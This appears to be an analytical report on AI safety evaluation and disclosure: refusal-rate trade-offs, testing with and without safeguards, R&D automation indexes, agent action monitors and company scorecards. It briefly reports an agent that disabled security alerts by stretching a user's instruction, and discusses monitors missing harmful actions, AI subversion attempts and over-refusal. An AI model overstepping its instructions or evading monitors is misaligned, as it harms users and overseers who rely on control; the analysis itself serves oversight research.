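A refusal rate may also be the wrong measure to plot on the curve. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) treats a safety test as a check of whether the model responded correctly to a given input. Refusing is only sometimes correct. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a refusal test, but a person in crisis may need sympathy and directions to human help. In a passage quoted by Ryan, Anthropic writes that in such a case "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure".

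On biology and computer security, the company recommends that models help with legitimate requests but withhold the operational details that would let someone do harm. If a model can only help fully or refuse, every ambiguous question forces a trade-off between safety and usefulness. A model that explains how an attack works in general and how to defend against it, without supplying working code, may do fairly well on both. A test that records only refusals would count that answer as compliance, so it wouldn't show the improvement.

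Tests that use single questions also fail to capture how people extract harmful material in practice. Kumari describes Anthropic's example of a user who asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative, and whose questions gradually turn into a plan for a romance scam. Anthropic fails a model if it responds inappropriately at any point in the conversation. This rule lowers scores, because a model with a 2% chance of a bad answer at each of five turns, independent of the others, fails 9.6% of conversations. Needless refusals should also be counted by conversation, because a 4% chance of one per turn means that 18% of innocent five-turn conversations contain at least one. A developer that reported harm by conversation and needless refusals by question would show 9.6% beside 4%, which makes the model look more permissive than the matched figures of 9.6% and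 18% do.

Anthropic also distinguishes observational tests, which record how a model behaves, from causal tests, which check whether a particular change altered its behaviour. A trade-off is a causal claim, because it means that making the model safer would make it less useful. Two observed rates can't establish that.

### Settings, pairs and costs

To show a trade-off, a developer would have to publish results for the same model at several settings. Often those settings already exist. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, so running the same harmful and harmless requests through both would give two points on the trade-off curve. A filter that blocks suspicious requests has a cut-off that the developer can adjust in small steps. Refusals learned in training are harder to vary, because each point may require a separately trained version of the model.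 As with a preregistered list of tests, the developer should choose the settings before it sees the results.

The tests of harm and usefulness also need to cover the same subject. The rates at which a model refuses requests for malware and answers questions about cookery don't show whether it can help a network defender. A system card from Anthropic from early 2026 reports separate tests of violating and benign requests, with a harder version of each. It also reports some web-search results at several levels of effort. Publishing the refusal rates for both kinds of request at each of those levels would bring the card closer to showing a trade-off curve.

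Outsiders can run matched tests too. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces an index that tests each model with harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm. It starts with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and leaves out subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgement. This makes the grading easier to defend, but trade-offs are probably sharpest in the excluded subjects. The index also averages the rates for harmful and harmless requests, so readers would need the two rates separately to see a trade-off.

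The same table should include cost, because a developer can often improve both rates by spending more, for instance by having a second model check every answer before the user sees it. The scorecard would then show no trade-off between safety and usefulness, although customers would pay more and wait longer. If one model costs twice as much per answer as another, a fair comparison would give the cheaper model the same budget.

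### Results with and without safeguards

A published refusal rate usually combines what the model learned in training with the filters and monitors around it. In an invented example, a developer tests B with and without an extra filter:

| Version | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| B alone | 85% | 4% |
| B with a filter | 97% | 9% |

Of every 100 harmful requests, B alone would answer 15. The filter stops 12 of those but raises the rate of needless refusals by five percentage points. Making B itself stricter would work less well, since on its own curve B refuses only about 93% of harmful requests at 9% needless refusals. A reader who saw only the second row couldn't make either comparison, and wouldn't know that an attacker who gets past the filter faces a model that refuses 85% of harmful requests.

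Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation FAR.AI, propose in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that companies publish the results of safety tests run both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards estimate what someone could do with a stolen or jailbroken model, and tests with safeguards estimate what an ordinary user could do with it. Together, the two results can lead to four different conclusions.

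| | Refuses reliably | Refuses unreliably |
|---|---|---|
| **Lacks dangerous ability** | Probably safe even to release openly | Probably safe now, but needs better safeguards before it becomes more capable |
| **Has dangerous ability** | Possibly safe behind a controlled service, if nobody steals the model | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

When Bowen and colleagues surveyed company practice in early 2025, only OpenAI, in its report on o1, gave detailed results for both protected and unprotected versions of a model. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3 and 3.5 for weapons risks, without defining the term, and published no matching results for the protected version. Google tested only the protected version of Gemini 1.5. Meta publicly described its weapons tests for Llama 3.1 in one sentence, without saying which version it had tested. In Meta's hacking tests,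 models supposedly running without guardrails still refused some requests. The report for DeepSeek-V3 contained no safety tests.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) also tried the method on four models. Since they couldn't get unprotected versions, they measured dangerous chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as requests from someone building a weapon. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A capability test alone would not have distinguished the two models. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it knew much less chemistry (45%), so a thief would gain less from it than from o1. The researchers describe the thresholds they used to sort the models as arbitrary.

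Testing without safeguards has become more common in at least some areas since the 2025 survey, which found outside evaluators working mostly with protected models. METR has tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards, and OpenAI and Anthropic did the same in some of the tests of Astra and Opus 5.5 described earlier. These individual cases don't show how many companies now publish results both with and without safeguards for the same test.

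Testing an unprotected model can be difficult in practice. Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse in the same process, so an unprotected version may not exist until someone builds one for the test. Unprotected models can also do damage. According to Ryan, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access, after incidents of its own. Data from everyday use is incomplete, because when a safeguard blocks an action, no one can see what the model would have done next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists this as one of the limits of the company's internal monitoring.

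### Why developers disclose losses

Developers sometimes report that a model got worse. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than earlier models, meaning its misbehaviour is harder for overseers to detect. Few outsiders could have measured this themselves. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 ranked last at refusing malicious requests when used as an agent.

The companies say they make such disclosures to be accountable. OpenAI publishes cases of misbehaviour so that others can examine its evidence and interpretations. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't share information that would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. A full trade-off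 curve may well be commercially sensitive, since it would show customers and rivals how much the safeguards reduce usefulness.

Developers can also benefit from disclosing a poor result. Anyone with access to a public model can measure its refusal rate, so a developer that reports a poor one reveals little that others couldn't find themselves, and gains credibility for its other figures. Some poor results also indicate a strength that customers want. A security firm might see Opus 5.5's low refusal rate as a reason to buy it, since the model also helped most with legitimate work.

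Anthropic's criticism of refusal rates appeared about seven weeks after Opus 5.5, and readers who accept it will judge the company less harshly for a low refusal rate. The timing is weak evidence that this was the motive. The argument about people in crisis is sound whoever makes it, and Anthropic also asks developers to report harmful compliance, a measure on which Opus 5.5 did badly.

Reporting a decline in a model's performance is better evidence of a developer's candour if only the developer could have found the decline than if outsiders would have found it within a week. In either case, the decline doesn't prove a trade-off. When a model improves at one thing and gets worse at another, the decline may have been necessary for the improvement, or the developer may have made an avoidable mistake. To find out which, the developer would have to compare versions of the model that differ only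 in the change it suspects caused the decline.

A developer has no reason to hide the weaknesses of a competitor's model. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Such an exchange can reveal a weakness that the model's own developer did not report. But a rival can test only the publicly available settings, so it learns little about the ones the developer tried and rejected.

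## Indicators that only the developer can measure

A rival that tests Claude through its public service can't see how much of Anthropic's research Claude does, how the company divides its computing power between safety and capability, or how often its internal monitoring fails. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are best placed to track how far AI is speeding up AI research, and that outsiders' guesses from indirect signals would be far less reliable. They also describe a collective action problem in which each company has a reason to wait for the others, because publishing such figures alone may help its competitors or attract regulators.

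### Fourteen metrics for automated research

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics that together track how far AI systems have automated AI research and development (R&D), and how this affects the pace of progress and human oversight. They also rate how sensitive each metric would be for a company to share.

| Metric | Data it needs | Sensitivity |
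|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Test results | Low |
| AI, people and mixed teams on the same tasks | Experiments with expert participants | Low to moderate |
| Detection of staged sabotage | Attacks in a copy of the company's systems | Low to moderate |
| Misalignment tests | Test results on sabotage, scheming and cheating | Low to moderate |
| Efficiency of computing | Computing power needed for a fixed score, year by year | Low to moderate |
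| Staff views on AI's usefulness | Regular surveys | Low |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | A survey at each major decision | High |
| Researchers' use of time | Time-tracking software | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI's work | Defect records, by level of human review | Moderate to high |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Incident records | Moderate to high |
| Number and performance of researchers | Personnel records | Moderate to high |
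| Division of computing power | Logs of computing jobs | High |
| Computing's share of R&D spending | Accounts | Moderate |
| What AI may do without approval | Access rules | Moderate to high |

Several of these indicators could show safety research falling behind capability research. The easiest to start with are task scores and staff surveys, if the company reports safety and capability work separately. Suppose AI doubles each capability researcher's output but raises each safety researcher's output by only 30%. The safety teams would then have to grow by 54% relative to the capability teams to keep the same balance of output. A company-wide average speed-up would hide this gap. One reason to expect a gap, given by Chan and colleagues, is that progress on safety is harder to measure and may therefore be harder to automate.

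A company can easily distort some of the metrics. It can reword a survey, or keep strict access rules but grant exceptions whenever someone asks. It can reduce its count of subversion attempts by looking for them less carefully. Spending and headcount are harder to fake because they also appear in accounts and on the payroll, but they are ambiguous. Computing's share of spending may rise because AI has taken over researchers' work, or because chips cost more. It is also unclear which way a company would want to distort its figures. High automation may impress investors, but Chan and colleagues warn that fear of government intervention could lead companies to understate it.

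They suggest that developers report four metrics confidentially to governments, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, subversion attempts, the division of computing power, and computing's share of spending. Confidentiality is suggested because the data could reveal a company's strategy, resources or security weaknesses. It also makes developers less tempted to use the numbers as advertising.

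However, pooling can hide a serious problem at one company. Suppose four companies report 20 subversion attempts each, and a year later one reports 50 while the others report 15 each. The public sees only that the total rose from 80 to 95. Pooling also protects secrets poorly when few companies take part. If there are only two, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's.

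### How Anthropic rates its own automation

Companies publish many results on research tasks and misalignment, but much less about their internal operations. Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many leading developers stopped disclosing how much computing power they used for pretraining. Anthropic went further than usual in September 2026, when it released figures on automation, the monitoring of its AI agents and how it divided its computing power.

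Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic describes AL4 as work that Claude "leads".

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or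 above, and none was at AL5.

At least 64% of the work was therefore at AL3, one level below the headline category. If the grader wrongly moved a tenth of that work up a level, the headline figure would rise by more than six points. The boundary between "close direction" and "supervision" allows such errors, and two Claude models may well make the same ones. But a consistently lenient grader should have inflated the February figure too, so leniency alone is a poor explanation for the rise, unless little work had reached AL3 by February or the grading changed in between.

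The share of work that Claude leads also depends on how tasks are weighted. If Claude leads 30 of 100 tasks, but those 30 used to take up only 10% of researchers' time, its share is 30% by number of tasks and 10% by time. Both figures are defensible, but neither measures how much faster research is going.

### Blocked actions and safety's share of computing power

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. A monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. Another system reviews completed work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

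These numbers show how often the monitors reacted, but not how often they failed. To estimate failures, Anthropic would need the test in Chan and colleagues' list that measures how often monitors catch staged sabotage. Suppose every real block was justified and real attacks were as easy to catch as staged ones. If the monitors caught 90% of staged attacks, they would have missed about 2,300 harmful actions in August. If they caught only half, they would have missed about 21,000, yet the published block rate would be the same.

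Anthropic also disclosed that safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI R&D between July 13 and 20, and about 12% of the computing power used for R&D driven by AI. This gives some reassurance that automation isn't only being used for capability research, but one week can't show a trend. Safety research could also grow while its share falls. If total computing power tripled and safety's share fell from 6% to 4%, safety research would have twice as much computing power as before.

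The definition of safety work could easily change the result. If Anthropic counted training a model to refuse dangerous requests as safety work, and that training used 4% of the total, the share would rise from 6% to 10% even though the work was the same. Press accounts differ on what the figure covers. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls it "safety monitoring", while Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, calls it safety work. Raj also reports Anthropic's caution that safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing as much computing power as training a leading model.

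### OpenAI's automated research intern

In *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, OpenAI reported a milestone instead of a percentage. It said that by its own measurements it had achieved an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

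That statistic doesn't contradict the claim, since an intern also needs help, but it shows that the claim's meaning depends heavily on how much help "under human direction" allows. To check the milestone, an outsider would need to know which tasks count, how often the system must succeed and how much help it may receive. Without those details, the claim could describe a system that finishes nine tasks in ten after one correction or one that finishes three in ten after constant correction.

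OpenAI also has a danger threshold for similar abilities. In the definition Chan and colleagues quote, a model reaches the "High" level for AI self-improvement when its effect equals giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". OpenAI's incentives here are opposite, because the intern milestone was a goal it had set itself, while reaching High is a reason for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has since placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High, so it didn't claim the success and deny the danger. A longer delay between the two announcements would have been suspicious. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the company as "making strong progress" towards it.

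### When a company's indicators disagree

When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it found no sustained doubling of the pace of AI development, although it had just reported that Claude led 26% of its research. Newer figures are closer to a doubling. The most detailed come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data.

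| Indicator | Source of the figure | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Work that Claude leads, August | Anthropic, rated by Claude | 26% |
| Pace of progress, Opus 5.5 card | Anthropic | At least 1.5× |
| Pace of progress, Haiku 5.5 card | Anthropic | 1.7× |
| Pace of progress, October | METR, using Anthropic's data | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Pace of progress, Mythos 5.2 card, November | Anthropic | 1.88× (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28) |
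| Productivity with the best internal model, October | Anthropic staff, in informal polls | About 12× |

METR's figure of 1.9 means that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It exceeds the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says the 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

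The staff's estimate of 12 is much higher because it answers a different question. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, since staff answered with little effort and one person's productivity is not the whole company's pace. Work that AI doesn't speed up also holds back the rest. If AI made half of all research work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the overall speed-up would be

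$$\frac{1}{0.5+0.5/12}\approx 1.85$$

The figure of one half is invented, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

The 26% of work that Claude leads can be reconciled with a near-doubling in a similar way. Suppose this work takes no human time, and the 10% of work below AL3 is no faster than before. The 64% at AL3 would then need to go about 1.5 times as fast to give an overall speed-up of 1.9. That is plausible, so the two indicators don't contradict each other. If the work at AL3 had needed to go 20 times as fast, at least one indicator would have been wrong or progress would have had another cause. The calculation assumes that the index measures shares of working time and that only labour limits progress. If computing power also limits progress, the required speed-up is higher.

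Some of the remaining disagreement comes from definitions. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the 1.9-fold acceleration. If the causes simply add up, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The baselines also differ. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the threshold that Chan and colleagues quote from Anthropic's policy refers to progress in 2018–2024. If progress in METR's baseline period was already 20% faster than in those earlier years, an acceleration of 1.9 by METR's measure is nearly 2.3 by the policy's.

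Disagreement between a company's indicators is not in itself a sign of dishonesty. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report but left in the 12-fold figure, although that figure makes its research look faster than any other figure does. The indicator that carries an obligation deserves the most scrutiny, because the company gains most from a favourable reading there. For Anthropic, that indicator is the doubling threshold, not the 26% figure.

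### Goals that a company sets and grades itself

Anthropic sets itself safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress towards them. The company therefore chooses how hard the goals are and what evidence counts, and it can revise a goal it is about to miss. If it set ten goals, achieved seven, and withdrew two of the other three before grading, it could truthfully report seven out of eight. A revision may have a good reason, such as a new kind of attack that makes the old goal pointless, but readers can judge the reason only if the company keeps every earlier version available and also grades the original goals.

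Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 includes the company's own assessment of risks from automated research. METR (2026) reviewed that section and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

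Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a speed-up above 2 as plausible, though Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

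Both the public and the private wording fit an estimate of 1.97, but "not yet by a factor of 2" is a poor summary of it because readers would probably imagine a comfortable margin. Publishing the estimate with its range, as Anthropic later did for Mythos 5.2, would have prevented the misunderstanding.

The grader's position inside the company also matters. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies Sam McCandlish as a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report on the pace of progress and on where the company stands against its own policy. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, so he doesn't appear to be minimising the acceleration. But a company could appoint someone less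 candid to the same role, and the public would have no easy way to tell.

### Records that have to add up

A company can make its internal figures much easier to check by fixing the definitions before it collects the data. For the automation index, that means keeping the same tasks, weights and grader from one report to the next. If the company adopts a new grader as Claude improves, it could rate some months with both graders, so that readers can separate a change in the work from a change in the grading.

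An auditor also needs the raw records, from which they could draw 400 tasks at random and have human experts or another company's model rate them without seeing Claude's ratings. If the true share at AL4 were 26%, the sample's estimate would usually be within about four points of it. That is accurate enough to confirm a rise from 1% to 26%, but not a rise from 26% to 28%.

METR's assessment shows that a company can open such records. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it could see, which includes scores for unreleased models, training data on computing power, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. It also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other researchers can't repeat the analysis. Evaluators placed inside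 companies may get deeper access, but the public would still have to trust them.

Figures are hardest to distort when they must agree with records that the company keeps for other purposes. Suppose a developer reports that it spent $10 billion on R&D, 70% of it on computing. At $2 per chip-hour, its logs should show about 3.5 billion chip-hours. If it also reports that 6% of this computing went to safety work, the jobs labelled as safety should total about 210 million chip-hours. The developer could still inflate that share by relabelling jobs, but every hour it adds to safety must come from another category, which may then look too small for the models it trained. If 5% of the safety labels were false, an auditor who inspected 100 randomly chosen safety jobs would have a 99% chance of finding at least one.

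Similar checks could cover staffing figures. Team lists should match the payroll. If Claude leads more of the work, time-tracking data should show researchers spending less time writing code and more time directing and reviewing AI. A company that sells shares to the public must also have its accounts audited, which gives some outside support to its reported total for R&D spending, but the accounts won't show whether a particular computing job made a model safer.

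The division of computing power is an obvious first indicator, since Chan and colleagues expect companies to track it closely already for planning and cost control. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic splits its computing power between capability and safety, but Globaia reports that Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached any conclusions.

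## How far outside graders and evaluators depend on the developer

METR could study the pace of research at Anthropic only because Anthropic opened its records. Outsiders who grade companies from public documents don't need permission, but they still depend on developers, who wrote most of those documents. People who test models need more from a developer, and the terms on which they get it affect what they find and what they can publish.

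### Three scorecards for companies

The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Two others are narrower. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), checks 16 companies against safety promises they made to the US government. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, rates 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. SaferAI is an organisation that assesses such policies.

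| | AI Safety Index | White House promises | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 37 | 30 | 65 |
| Evidence | Public material and a survey of the companies | What each company has published about itself | The framework alone |
| Scale | A+ to F | 1 or 0 | 0% to 100% |
| Scorers | Seven outside experts | Two researchers, who discussed disagreements with their colleagues | Two researchers, with two more checking |
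| Total | Average of the experts' grades | Share of the 30 points | Even average of four dimensions |
| Highest and lowest | Anthropic (C+), Mistral (F) | OpenAI (83.3%), Apple (13.3%) | Anthropic (34%), Cohere (8%) |

The experts behind the index give a company one grade for each domain, not each indicator, and decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute converts the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

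Small differences in score can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because it scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. If all seven experts graded all six domains and every grade counts equally, raising three or four of the 42 grades by one step would have kept OpenAI at C+.

One of the 37 indicators is whether a company engaged with the institute's own survey. Five companies answered it, and they took the top five places. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, and answers also give the experts more evidence to credit. But the credit for answering could have decided at least one place by itself. Z.ai, which answered, beat Alibaba Cloud, which didn't, by 0.88 to 0.87. With equal weights throughout, the difference between an A and an F on that indicator is worth about 0.07 points.

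The index also covers conduct that no developer would grade in a system card, such as military use and the treatment of whistleblowers. The experts considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written but thought Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They could reach that conclusion because the index accepts evidence from outside the company. But a grader that is independent of developers isn't necessarily neutral. The index also considers whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, so a company may lose credit for disagreeing with the statement, whatever its safety practices.

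Wang and colleagues counted all 30 indicators equally to avoid choosing weights. But they split each promise into between two and seven indicators, so promises with more indicators count for more. The promise to report publicly on models has seven and the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws has two, so the first counts three and a half times as much.

Yes-or-no questions didn't remove the need for judgement either. Before they talked, the two scorers agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores. Two people awarding points at random, at the study's average rate, would agree about half the time, so the scorers were only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

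### What an average hides

Suppose company A scores 90 for transparency, 90 for cybersecurity and 15 for its safeguards against weapons misuse, while company B scores 65 on all three. Both average 65, although A may be far more dangerous. With weights $w_i$ and scores $x_i$, an average is

$$\sum_i w_i x_i$$

so a loss of one point on indicator $i$ disappears if the company gains $w_i/w_j$ points on indicator $j$. A company that wants a higher total will look for the cheapest points, wherever they are.

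In the AI Safety Index, Anthropic got a D+ for existential safety, which covers a company's plans for keeping control of highly advanced AI. If the index's six domains count equally, Anthropic could have got an F in that domain and still finished first with a C+ overall.

A similar thing happens in the ratings of safety frameworks, where xAI and Nvidia both total 16%.

| | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Average | Geometric mean |
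|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% | 13.9% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% | 14.9% |

xAI's framework says more about which risks exist and much less about what the company will do to reduce them. The geometric mean, $(x_1x_2\cdots x_n)^{1/n}$, penalises such a gap and puts Nvidia ahead. A stricter rule would use only the lowest score, which gives xAI 5% and Nvidia 11%.

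The right rule for combining scores depends on whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. An average makes sense for two tests of the same property. It makes much less sense when a single failure could cause a disaster, because good whistleblower protection won't stop a thief from stealing the model. Using the lowest score as the total is the easiest rule to distort, since one unreliable measurement can determine the result. Stelling and colleagues publish the separate scores beside the total, which lets readers apply their own rule.

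### Points for publishing

No developer took part in the grading by Wang and colleagues, who gave a point only when a company's own documents showed that it had kept that part of its promise. They ignored leaks, press coverage and outside analysis, partly to treat all companies alike. As a result, they write, "companies themselves control their scores by deciding what information to publish".

Suppose ten practices make a company safer, and a grader counts only the ones a company documents. Company A follows nine and documents four, while company B follows six and documents them all. A scores 40% and B scores 60%, although A is safer. If A adopts the tenth practice without announcing it, its score stays at 40%. If it instead documents the other five practices it already follows, its score rises to 90% without making anyone safer.

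There is still a good case for scoring silence as zero, because it comes close to what a sceptical reader should assume and gives companies a reason to disclose. Wang and colleagues also think most companies could say more without harming their finances or security. But the resulting score is better as an incentive to publish than as a measure of safety.

The problem is worst for security. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on their promise to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. Some may have weak protection, while others may not want to describe their defences to thieves, but both get the same score.

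The study also gives two averages for this promise, 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. Only the 17% fits its other figures. The promise has three indicators, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points in total. Only five companies earned any points and none earned all three, so together they earned at most ten, or 20.8%.

Promises that don't apply to a company distort scores in a different way. Companies that make no audio or images automatically received all four points for watermarking them, as many points as Apple received in the whole study. On model weights, by contrast, a company that largely doesn't develop models could still score zero.

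Stelling and colleagues also give zero for anything a framework doesn't mention, and they score "we will" above "we may consider". They acknowledge that a company with strong but undocumented practices could rank below one with weaker practices and clearer documents. Companies get credit for a promise whether or not they keep it. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

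California's SB-53 can discourage developers from making the firm commitments that would improve their ratings. The law requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, so a firm promise carries a legal risk that a vague one may not.

### Why three scorecards agree

Four companies appear on all three scorecards, in nearly the same order.

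| | AI Safety Index | White House promises | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 80.0% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 83.3% | 33% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 76.7% | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 66.7% | 21% |

The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because all three groups relied heavily on documents written by the same companies. If Anthropic writes more and better documents than Meta, it will do well on all three scorecards whether or not its models are safer. The scorecards also overlap in method. The index's four indicators for safety frameworks have the same names as the four dimensions that Stelling and colleagues used.

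Readers also learn little from a score unless they know the standard behind it. OpenAI's scores of 83.3% and 33% are compatible because Wang and colleagues used a minimum standard for keeping a promise, while Stelling and colleagues compared frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. By Stelling and colleagues' standard, a company that copied the best provision from every competitor's framework would still score only 54%.

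A grader can also have ties to a company. SaferAI helped G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which then ranked third of 12, ahead of those from Meta and Google DeepMind. The grading may have been lenient, or the people who helped G42 may have known what a rater would look for. In the second case, the framework may deserve its score but be weak evidence about the company. Stelling and colleagues disclose the tie in a footnote and publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check G42's.

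### A composite with estimated parts

Scorecards for models have a further problem when no one has run the same tests on every model. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) collected seven indicators for ten models from system cards, safety reports and independent tests. The indicators are capability, resistance to one attack, resistance to 100 attacks, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), privacy, transparency and auditability (how well outsiders can check a model). The paper converted them all to a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

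Ulurmak and Kurban mark 13 of the 70 scores as estimates. A second table, which classifies the sources differently, lists 27 as estimates and five as mixtures of reported and estimated figures, leaving 38 taken directly from a public source. For resistance to 100 attacks, only the results for Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 are listed as reported. Ulurmak and Kurban themselves warn against inferring such a result from a single-attack test without a detailed account of the attacks, because the chance that at least one of many attacks succeeds depends on how similar the attacks are.

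The composite safety score averages the six indicators other than capability. GPT-5.3 gets 0.705 and Gemini 3 gets 0.687. Both averages include a 100-attack score that the second table lists as an estimate, and an error of 0.11 in either estimate would be enough to close the gap.

The composite also mixes how a model behaves with how much its developer discloses:

| | Gemini 3 | Mistral Large 3 | Gap |
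|---|---|---|---|
| Four indicators of behaviour | 0.695 | 0.655 | 0.04 |
| Transparency and auditability | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| All six | 0.687 | 0.547 | 0.14 |

Disclosure accounts for most of Gemini's lead, and the second table lists both of Mistral's disclosure scores as estimates. A customer who took 0.14 as a difference in behaviour would overestimate the behavioural difference more than threefold. The order can also change, since Llama 4 has the best score for resisting 100 attacks but Claude Opus 4.5 has the best composite score.

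Ulurmak and Kurban don't rank the models, and they argue against a single safety score. They would report a model's behaviour separately from the source of each number and from who did the testing and with what access. Their own table is a good argument for this, since the composite score looks equally precise for every model.

### What test reports omit about the testers

Evaluators who run tests rely much less on company documents, but they depend on the developer in other ways, which readers can judge only if the evaluation report describes them. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for such reports. It covers who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, their access and resources, the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Integrity here includes how the developer chose the evaluators, what it paid them and what their contract forbids.

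Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each feature, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a full account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity. Only three reports had anything on integrity, all from developers (one from Cohere and two from Google). The seven reports by outside testers (Apollo Research, METR and the British and American government institutes) all scored zero on integrity, although those are the reports in which readers most need that information.

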